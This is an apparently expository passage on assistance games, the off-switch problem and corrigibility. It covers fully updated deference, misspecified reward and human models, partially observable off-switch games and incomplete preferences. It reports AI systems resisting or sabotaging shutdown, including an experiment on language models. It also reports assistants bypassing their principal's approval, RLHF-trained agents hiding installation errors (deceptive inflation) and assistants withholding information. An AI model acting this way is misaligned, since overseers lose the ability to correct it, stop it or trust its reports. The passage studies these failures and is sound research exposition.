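Staying on is now worth close to 100, compared with 60 for shutting down, so the AI has a reason to avoid the button even at the start, while it is still uncertain. Let T be the utility function the AI will end up with after seeing all the evidence it can get. The AI defers no more than one that had T as its fixed goal from the beginning. If T differs from V, it may resist correction. It may also resist attempts to change its initial probabilities, since different ones could lead it to a utility function other than T.

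Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people wouldn't solve this, because it contradicts the second premise. The AI expects people to do well only if their behaviour depends on the right function, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities, as the assistant did while its principal was on a plane. Arbital suggests that an AI would instead have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it allows for that belief, and nobody has worked out how to build such an AI.

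Defenders of assistance games reply that it matters whether the AI is right that shutting it down would be a mistake. If the true goal is among its candidates and it reasons well, shutting it down really would leave people worse off by their own standards. If the AI is wrong, the cause is a bad prior or some other false belief. In Yudkowsky's example, V isn't one of the three functions, so the AI could never have learned it. This reply shows that fully updated deference isn't a separate flaw in using uncertainty, but not that anyone can write a suitable prior. A more capable AI won't necessarily correct a bad prior either, because it uses that prior to decide what counts as a mistake.

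Some researchers who largely accept this diagnosis still think Yudkowsky's argument matters. They doubt that anyone will soon find a method of learning human values that gives the right answer even with unlimited evidence. They had hoped deference would make such a method unnecessary, since people could switch off an AI that had learned the wrong values. The argument shows that uncertainty about goals can't provide this safeguard by itself, because the AI may stop deferring even if it is converging on the wrong goal. It doesn't establish how soon that happens, so uncertainty could still be useful for a long time in systems that have much left to learn.

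Another possible reply is that an AI will never fully update, because behaviour can't completely identify a person's goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a simple case in which compressing a folder is the only best action under one goal, while compressing it and leaving it alone are equally good under another. The assistant initially considers the goals equally likely, then sees the principal compress a folder. Even if she is almost perfectly rational, the probability it assigns to the first goal rises only to about two-thirds, because she would have compressed the folder half the time under the second goal. Seeing her compress more folders would raise the probability further, so this limit applies only to a single action.

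Some uncertainty is permanent. For example, an assistant can't tell whether its principal is rational and has one set of rewards, or is anti-rational and has exactly the opposite rewards. Both explanations predict the same decisions about the off switch, so waiting for her decision won't help the assistant choose between them. Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to defer only if the principal's next decision can reduce it. Deference could continue indefinitely if she has new private information each time, such as which of this week's folders her colleagues still need.

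### When the assistant's model is wrong

The assistant may also ignore an order because it can't imagine a good reason for it. Suppose the principal has now heard about the legal hold and says, "Leave the files alone." An assistant that considers only A and B will treat her instruction as a mistake and never follow it. Leaving the files alone is worth 0, while compressing them is worth 6 under A and 5 under B, so compressing is better whatever probabilities the assistant assigns. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot optimising an estimated reward can follow an order only if the order is the best choice under at least one of the rewards the robot considers.

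In the simulations in "Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017), robots whose models left out features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed. This suggests that designers who are unsure what matters to people should include too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

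Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the reward function that best explains that order alone, then checks whether it would have followed the order based on that function. With a good model, it nearly always would have. Frequent failures suggest a missing feature, so the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

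*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example that this check fails to catch. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) A robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it represents both as the same action, and whenever it tries to perform that action it performs the bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the check, then performs the bad action in every round. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

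Carey's main examples involve a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as the working one, and it learns about θ from her orders. But it prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so her orders don't change what it does. If she convinces it that θ = 1, it becomes more confident in an action that actually loses 50. This loss occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders she gives.

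Adding a shutdown button that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Carey then tries several remedies:

| Change to the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| Code forces it to shut down when told to | Works: the human gets 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works | The faulty robot avoids it |
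| A large reward for shutting down | The robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong |
| A reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from continuing | Works if avoiding the button has a small cost, fails if it brings a small gain |

In the last case, the small gain might come from using the button's parts for something else. The method depends on a detail that designers may not be able to predict.

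These examples prove that failure is possible, and Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 to produce it. They don't contradict the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assume the robot has the right model. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button mainly for cases where something has gone wrong with the system, and a wrong model is one of those cases. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one.

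In their later paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No gain on the task could then justify evading a shutdown. This would protect against Carey's sign error, which affects only the value of the task, but not against an error in the part of the program that recognises or ranks the instruction.

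The same paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave a model several tasks and warned it that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Some models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in a user's message, even though the system prompt normally has priority. The experiment shows that models don't reliably give shutdown instructions priority, but it doesn't test the off-switch theorem, because nobody measured how uncertain the models were about what their users wanted.

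### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the basic off-switch game, the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, lets the assistant have private information too. They find that the assistant may then act alone even when the human is perfectly rational, both sides want the same thing, and the assistant's model is correct.

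In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
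| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the principal has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The average payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for her decision only on modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. She still refuses modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and approves it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can do without communicating. The assistant bypasses her half the time because she would wrongly block legacy code on version 1.0.

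If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it has written, she would approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies. Conversely, if the human can communicate everything she has observed, never deferring is among the best strategies, because the assistant can then decide as well as she can.

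The effect of partial communication is less predictable. Allowing more possible messages never reduces the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce deference. The longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. A second version of the file game has three equally likely systems (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code.

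| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always wait. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can approve type B code on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0, but she has to know that the code is type B to approve it on 1.1. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking, so that she can infer from any request that the code is type B. The average rises to 4/3, and the assistant waits only half as often.

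The human benefits from the assistant's independence in both examples, at least by the payoffs in the tables. Garber and colleagues point out that those payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case an assistant that bypasses her could do harm she would have prevented. Also, if she doesn't realise that a request for approval is itself informative, more information can lead her to worse decisions, so the assistant may have an incentive to give her less. The paper doesn't establish how often such cases arise in practice, and it assumes a single round in which asking doesn't reduce the payoff.

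### When the assistant doesn't value information

Even with a correct model, an assistant might not value information in the way these theorems assume. This hardly matters in the basic off-switch game, where waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be. Even a robot that plans for the worst case has no reason to avoid waiting. But waiting may be the worse choice if the human might err or if interrupting her has a downside. The case for waiting then depends on averaging over the possible outcomes, and a robot that doesn't maximise expected utility may decide differently, like the worst-case planner that compressed the files on the shared drive without asking.

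Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this sort of reason might keep AI agents from deferring. The standard result that free information never hurts assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and expects to update its beliefs correctly. Suppose the principal's replies are free and always correct, but the assistant knows that it will misread half of them at random. As the assistant reads them, the replies carry no information, so an assistant that updated correctly would ignore them and compress the files, which is worth 5.95. If the assistant instead knows that it will take every reply at face value, it expects to delete needed files half the time under B. Asking is then worth only about 5.2, so it would do better not to ask.

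## What happens when the AI's model of the human is wrong?

An assistant that updates its probabilities correctly can still become certain of something false, because Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities on the assistant's list. Suppose the old files on the shared drive are under a legal hold (column C), but the assistant considers only junk (A) and files that someone needs (B). It checks the access log every month, assuming that a junk folder goes unvisited in 95% of months and a needed folder in 60%. The files under the hold actually go unvisited in 99% of months, since nobody has a reason to open them.

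Each month without a visit multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. The assistant starts out 95% confident in A, which is odds of 19 to 1. After four months without a visit, the odds pass 104 to 1, the threshold for deleting without asking. After a year without a visit, the assistant would be 99.98% confident in A.

With enough data, the probabilities settle on the hypothesis *h* that makes this sum smallest:

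Σ_o P(o) · ln(P(o) / P_h(o))

Here P(o) is the true probability of an observation *o*, and P_h(o) is its probability under *h*. The sum is again the KL divergence, which measures how badly *h* predicts what happens. It is about 0.02 for A and 0.46 for B, so the assistant becomes certain of A. Because the assistant's probabilities for A and B must add up to one, evidence against B counts as evidence for A even though both are false.

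The assistant can make the same mistake even when its list of goals is complete. It gets P_h(o) from its model of the human, so an error in that model can lead it to favour the wrong goal.

### Errors about how people choose

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The learner in the paper picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

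Their first result is discouraging: if actions lie on a continuous scale, then for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Under one extreme reward, she favours a tiny interval around that number a billion times more strongly than the model predicts. The interval can be so narrow that this barely changes her overall behaviour, but her one recorded choice is strong evidence for that reward, and the learner misses it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

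A learner that keeps a full probability distribution isn't necessarily safer. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan showing that Bayesian inference can reach opposite conclusions from two similar models, though later work found Bayesian inference stable under a different measure of similarity.

Their second result is more hopeful:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

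The constant *c* comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better. Under this assumption, halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error.

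That limit can be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues also derive a cap on the KL divergence when the assistant gets the person's discount factor wrong. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the cap is 500. Even a model that gave each of the five actions equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most about 1.6.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Simulated people crossed small grids while overestimating their control or caring too much about the near future. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the human model from a near-perfect player towards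 an imitation of these people, the estimate of where the players wanted to land improved. But in every experiment the learner inferred only one number, which left few rewards that could explain the same behaviour.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allowed any reward function and worked out exactly which errors are harmless when data is unlimited. If the assistant only needs a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the assistant also has to rank all the other policies correctly, for example because the best one may be unavailable, the model can be wrong only about β. With a model that assumes perfect choices, no errors are harmless.

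An error about β is harmless here because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their ranking. The scale would still matter to an assistant that had to weigh those rewards against the downside of an interruption.

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that however small the error in the discount factor, enough potential-based shaping can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. They had expected a small error to do only slight damage. The problem arises because shaping makes different rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose compressing the files earns a one-time reward of 5. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't distinguish this from a reward of −85 now and 10 for each later month in which the files stay compressed, because those later rewards are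 worth 90 today. If the principal's discount factor is really 0.89, they are worth only about 81. The second reward function then values compressing at about −4, which is worse than leaving the drive alone. Small errors about how the environment responds to actions can do the same damage.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for deleting a file are very close, but they lead to opposite actions.

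The two groups' results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case over all reward functions. An assistant that preferred simple reward functions would be very unlikely to choose one that gives −85 followed by 10 a month. Restricting the candidate reward functions can avoid the problem, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, provided the true one is still among them. Better models of humans will probably improve an assistant's inferences in ordinary cases, but nobody can guarantee this for every case.

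### Options the person didn't have

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

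The Boltzmann model compares the chosen option with everything else the person could have chosen, so the assistant has to know what the other options were. Suppose the IT department tells the principal to delete an old folder today or lose the whole drive. She deletes the folder, although a colleague needs it. Her choice is almost no evidence that the folder is junk, because deleting it was better than losing the drive whether or not anyone needed the folder. But if the assistant thinks she could also have compressed the folder or left it alone, it will expect her to delete it 69% of the time under A and almost never under B. After seeing this one choice, the assistant will be almost certain that the folder is junk.

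Freedman and colleagues tested five types of error on simulated maps with lava, running 24 cases of each. They measured regret, or how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every type, so at least half the cases of each type did no harm. The worst type had a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, while the other means ranged from −0.04 to 0.23. In the worst type, the robot's list omitted some of the person's real options and included a better one that she didn't have. Her choice could then be the worst option on the robot's list, which could lead the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted. The IT department's ultimatum is an example of this type of error.

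The researchers mostly picked the options at random, so these figures don't measure how often people face such choices. They also tested one realistic bias, in which a person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route didn't reach the goal, so she demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

### What an evaluator can't see

People who rate an AI's work often see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches an AI in this situation. The paper assumes that the evaluator infers what happened from what she sees, and prefers the behaviour she believes is better. Standard RLHF interprets her preferences as if she had seen everything.

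Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the evaluator judges it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the outcome, counting zero when she doesn't, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

RLHF maximises J_obs. Compare the policy it produces with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. The AI looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
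- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ and J are both lower. The AI corrects the evaluator's underestimate, but at the expense of the work itself.

Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, RLHF's mistakes always involve at least one of these. This follows from the equation because when RLHF selects a policy that is truly worse, J is lower and J_obs is higher, so E⁺ must have risen or E⁻ must have fallen.

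In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install the CUDA software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or use a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10, skipping 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8. When the evaluator sees no message, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure, so she values the result at −2.

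| Agent's choice | True average | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −2 |
| Install normally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, since E⁺ rises from 0 to 3. Hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than installing normally, unless the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 62.5% chance of hiding a failure.

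Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. In another example from the same paper, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the evaluator suspects that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to produce long logs to show that it did the work, even though she dislikes reading them.

Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could fix this by giving the learning algorithm an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. They used simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four test cases, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine the answer. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so feedback can't rule out a reward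 function that gives an enormous reward for a successful installation with errors set to be hidden.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody could write down an evaluator's probability for every sequence of events that could happen on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling her beliefs about a smaller number of features she cares about. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball, because evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have attributed the praise to grasping instead of hovering.

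In this model, each feature is present in an outcome at some strength. The outcome's value is the sum of each feature's strength times how much the evaluator likes that feature. Her feedback is the same sum, calculated with the strengths she believes are present. An assistant that knows her beliefs can solve for her likes and dislikes.

Suppose the features are space freed and needed files lost. After one report, the evaluator believes that the assistant freed space and lost nothing, a belief of (1, 0), and scores the result at 10, so freeing space is worth 10. After a second report, she suspects a loss, a belief of (1, 0.5), and scores the result at −45. Losing needed files is therefore worth −110, since 10 + 0.5 × (−110) = −45. The assistant can then calculate that a deletion that frees space but loses needed files, (1, 1), is worth −100, even though the evaluator has never been sure that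 needed files were lost.

The remaining ambiguity disappears if her beliefs linearly cover every combination of features that can occur, meaning that each combination is a weighted sum of her beliefs. The beliefs (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) cover (1, 1). If she had believed after every report that nothing was lost, the assistant would have had only (1, 0) and could never have learned how bad a loss is.

The developers still need to know her features and beliefs, but Lang and Forré weaken this requirement. A richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if its own ambiguity vanishes. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they report no experiments. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors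 in the inferred values.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

The agent that hid its errors was maximising the wrong objective, but an assistant that shares the principal's goals can also have a reason to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) examines this possibility. In these games, as in the partially observable off-switch game, neither player necessarily sees everything.

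Free information never hurts a person who decides perfectly and alone, but it can hurt a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a folder is equally likely to contain invoices or contracts, and keeping it is better than deleting it by 10 units for invoices and by 30 for contracts. The principal is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.25. If she doesn't know what is inside, she sees an average difference of 20 and makes the wrong choice 0.7% of the time, which loses 0.13 units on average. If the assistant tells her the folder contains invoices, she then sees a difference of only 10 and makes the wrong choice 7.6% of the time. When the assistant always tells her the contents, her average loss across both cases rises to 0.39 units.

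Keeping the folder was always best in this case, so the information couldn't improve her decision. If keeping were better by 20 for contracts and worse by 20 for invoices, telling her would gain almost 10 units. The argument for hiding the information therefore depends on the assistant's model of her. An assistant that wrongly thinks the same option is always best may withhold the fact that would have led her to correct it.

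An assistant can also learn what someone wants by hiding information from her. Suppose the principal must delete or compress a folder that is 90% likely to be junk, and an access log would show whether anyone needs it. If the folder is junk, deleting it is 4 units better than compressing it. If someone needs it, deleting is worse by either 105 units or 5, depending on how much lost files bother her, and the assistant considers both equally likely. If she sees the log, she deletes junk and compresses needed files in either case, so the assistant learns nothing about her. Without the log, she deletes only if lost files don't bother her much. Laidlaw and Russell found that decisions made under uncertainty reveal more about a person's priorities.

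Withholding the log makes the result for today's folder about 2 units worse on average. But knowing how she feels gains the assistant about 1.6 units on each later folder of the same kind that has no log, so withholding the log is worthwhile if there are at least two such folders.

This reason no longer applies if she can tell the assistant how much lost files bother her. It also doesn't apply if she chooses with the assistant's learning in mind, because she could look at the log and still act as she would have without it. The two of them can then do at least as well with the log as without it.

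A hidden log could also be a message. If an assistant knew about the legal hold but had no way to mention it, she and the assistant could agree that a blank log means "leave this folder alone". She would not see the log, but she would learn not to touch the folder, which matters more. They wouldn't need this code if the assistant could write her a sentence.

### Can the assistant notice or limit its mistakes?

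One remedy is to check how well the best hypothesis fits the evidence, not just whether it fits better than the others. This works when the evidence is surprising even under that hypothesis. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should switch to a safe default if a person chooses something its model treats as impossible, though they didn't test this. Milli and colleagues had a robot check whether its model could explain each order. This helped in simulations, but the robot in Carey's example, which confuses two actions, passes the check despite its error.

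The legal hold would pass too, because a year without visits has a probability of 54% under A. To notice the problem, the assistant would need a different kind of evidence, such as the company's list of legal holds.

A wider list of hypotheses that includes C gives the assistant a reason to check the list of holds. Suppose it starts with 94% for A, 5% for B and 1% for C. After a quiet year, the probability of C has risen to only 1.7%, and deleting still has the highest expected value of the four original options. But checking first would avoid a loss of 100 units in 1.7% of cases, so it is worth doing if the check itself loses less than about 1.7 units. Without C, the assistant would calculate that checking had no value.

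The experimental support for widening is mixed. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models included irrelevant features did better than robots whose models were missing features. Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming that people had more options rather than fewer, partly because mean regret was slightly negative when the robot's list added extra options to the person's own and the best option was one the person had. That mean was −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the benefit could easily be chance. When the best option was one of the extra ones, mean regret was 0.23, so a longer list did harm on average. Widening also makes the goal harder to identify, because more hypotheses fit the same behaviour. If the assistant allows every combination of planner and reward, behaviour can't identify the goal at all.

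Another remedy is to make the assistant less confident by giving all evidence less weight, but this delays the mistake without preventing it. If the assistant gives each month's log half its normal weight, the odds of A after a quiet year are about 300 to 1 instead of 4,700 to 1, which is still enough for it to delete the files. At a tenth of the normal weight, it would take ten years to become as sure as it otherwise would in one. The discount also slows the assistant just as much when its model is right.

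In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot lowers its confidence only in its estimates of preferences that were poorly taught. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and keeps the cup away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot using an ordinary update may infer that she doesn't mind coffee near people. The paper's robot uses an earlier method to detect which features she neglected, based on how her demonstrations vary. It keeps its estimate for the laptop, discards its estimate for distance from people, and assumes that objects a language model classifies as irrelevant don't matter. It then asks her to compare two movements that differ in distance from people, and tells her to focus on that distance.

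In simulations, discarding the poor estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over standard questioning when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people's attention matched the robot's model exactly, which favoured the method. In a study with real users, which is stronger evidence, the corrected estimates and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned. But the method needs a list that includes every relevant feature. An assistant could use it to detect that the principal had said too little about lost files, but not to add a legal hold that was missing from the list.

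## What if the principal has no complete or stable utility function?

The methods so far assume that the principal has a single, fixed utility function, whether or not the assistant can find it. But she may have no ranking for some pairs of options, or her ranking may change over time. In either case, no single, fixed utility function would describe her, so giving the assistant a longer list of candidate functions would not help.

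Suppose the shared drive also holds a folder of photographs and chat logs from an old team. Deleting it would protect the privacy of people who have since left, and keeping it would preserve a record of their work. The principal knows everything relevant about the folder and cares about both the privacy and the record, but after thinking it over she finds neither choice better. With the old project files, learning a missing fact would have settled what to do.

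### Gaps and ties

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace gaps in people's preferences to values that people can't measure on a common scale. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, then tries to combine those judgements into one ranking, and then acts. The person can sometimes rank one pair of options but not another. People are usually willing to trade off their values within a narrow task, so a single utility function may describe them well enough there.

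Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in making a stronger claim, that there is no correct weight for each value when values such as liberty and equality conflict. If so, an assistant that tries to estimate the weights is looking for something that doesn't exist. Philosophers still dispute Berlin's view, but the assistant faces this problem even if the view is true of only some of a person's choices.

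It isn't obvious how to tell such a gap from a tie, but slightly improving one option can help. Suppose the principal can't decide whether to keep or delete a folder of photographs, and the assistant offers to remove the duplicates, which frees a little space and harms nobody. Keeping the trimmed folder is slightly better than keeping the original, so if keeping and deleting had been equally good, keeping the trimmed folder would be better than deleting. But the principal may well be as undecided as before. In that case, the original two choices were not equally good, and since neither was better, she had no ranking of them. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

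One reply is that she does have a ranking but can't make it out. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has one utility function but can't distinguish two options whose utilities differ by less than some threshold. This person would also stay undecided after a small improvement to one option. However, she would never lose more than the threshold by choosing wrongly, so the model fits a choice between two similar brands of coffee better than it fits the folder, where a lot is at stake by either standard.

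### Can a probability distribution stand in for a gap?

A defender of the probabilistic model could represent the principal's indecision as uncertainty, for example as a 50% chance that keeping the folder is better by 8 units and a 50% chance that deleting it is better by 8. The average difference is zero, which seems to capture her indecision.

The match no longer holds once the assistant offers to remove the duplicates. If that adds 1 unit to keeping in both cases, keeping is better by 1 on average, so the assistant keeps the folder. It would do the same with every similar folder, although the principal is still undecided about all of them. The model also overestimates the value of asking, because she has no ranking to report. It values learning her "true" ranking at 4 units on average, so the assistant would interrupt her whenever it put the burden of the interruption below 4. If she picks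 something just to end the conversation, the assistant will treat her answer as evidence about her values and apply it to other folders.

The reply is partly right. If neither choice is worse by her standards, an assistant that keeps the folder hasn't made a mistake, and in a single case it hardly matters how it chose. The harm comes from repeating such choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that reliably push people towards particular careers or social arrangements before those people have formed a preference.

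An engineer could also keep the probabilities but change how the assistant uses them. For example, the assistant might treat one option as better only if it is more than 95% likely to be better, and otherwise leave the two unranked. The folder would then stay unranked with or without its duplicates. But the assistant would no longer be maximising expected utility, and if the engineer raised the threshold to 100%, the exact probabilities would stop mattering.

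### A set of utility functions

The set model starts from that last case. An option *p* is at least as good as an option *q* if and only if every utility function in a set 𝒰 agrees:

Σ_x p(x) · u(x) ≥ Σ_x q(x) · u(x) for every u in 𝒰

Here p(x) is the probability that option *p* leads to outcome *x*, so each side is an expected utility. If the functions order the options differently, the options are unranked. The folder example needs two functions, one for privacy and one for the historical record.

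| Option | Privacy | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 8 | 0 |
| Keep | 0 | 8 |
| Keep without duplicates | 1 | 9 |

Removing the duplicates is an improvement under both functions, but keeping is not comparable with deleting, whether or not the duplicates are removed. The model therefore reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument without special adjustment.

In 1962, Robert Aumann began studying what remains of expected utility theory without the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that if a person satisfies the other standard axioms, and the outcomes meet a technical condition, a set of utility functions represents the person's preferences. The person considers one option at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected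 utility. The set is unique in a well-defined sense. So if the principal's preferences have gaps but are otherwise consistent, a set of utility functions describes them exactly.

Under this definition, *p* is strictly better if no function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Adding captions to the photographs would count as an improvement if it helped the record and left privacy unchanged. A stricter test would require every function to rank the better option higher. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, works out which preferences a compact set of functions can represent in this stricter way.

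A set of functions can also represent the assistant's ignorance, as it did when the assistant kept every reward function that fitted the principal's behaviour. More evidence shrinks that kind of set, but it won't shrink the set for the folder, because both functions are really hers.

### Forced choices that look like mistakes

People often have to choose even when they have no preference. Developers who collect comparisons for chatbots, for instance, usually don't let people say that two responses are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show how such forced choices make a perfectly rational person look error-prone.

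They assume that she has two utility functions and resolves a conflict by weighting them. Her weight on the first function averages *t* but varies a little from one choice to the next, because she has no fixed exchange rate in mind. If option *x* is better than *y* by d₁ under the first function and by d₂ under the second, the probability that she picks *x* is approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

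Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and a larger *s* means steadier weights.

When she chooses between deleting and keeping the folder, d₁ is 8 and d₂ is −8. If t = 0.55 and s = 20, she deletes about two-thirds of such folders. An assistant that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that deleting is slightly better and that she chooses wrongly a third of the time. If deleting were better by 8 for privacy and by 6 for the record, she would delete almost every time. So her apparent errors occur mostly where her values conflict.

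An assistant that is certain of the principal's utility function never defers to her if it thinks she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational and can answer "incomparable", and the assistant models her using several utility functions, no other action is better than deferring under that model. Their proof that she looks error-prone depends on their account of how people settle conflicts, though they cite other accounts with the same effect. The proof doesn't show how much of the disagreement in real comparison data comes from incomparable options and how much from carelessness.

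They also show that an assistant can learn from such answers. In a simulation, a person with two utility functions could select both options when each function favored a different one. From 100 of these choices among 60 options, the program closely recovered both functions except for their numerical scales. It learned how each function ordered the options, but not how many units of one function were worth a unit of the other.

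### Choosing without probabilities

An assistant with a set of functions still has to do something. Return to the old project files, and suppose the assistant has no basis for assigning probabilities to column A (the files are junk) and column B (someone needs them). It could use one of three rules:

- *Dominance* rules out an option if another is at least as good under every function and better under at least one.
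- *Worst case* picks the option whose lowest utility is highest.
- *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one in the same column. The shortfall is the regret, and the assistant picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

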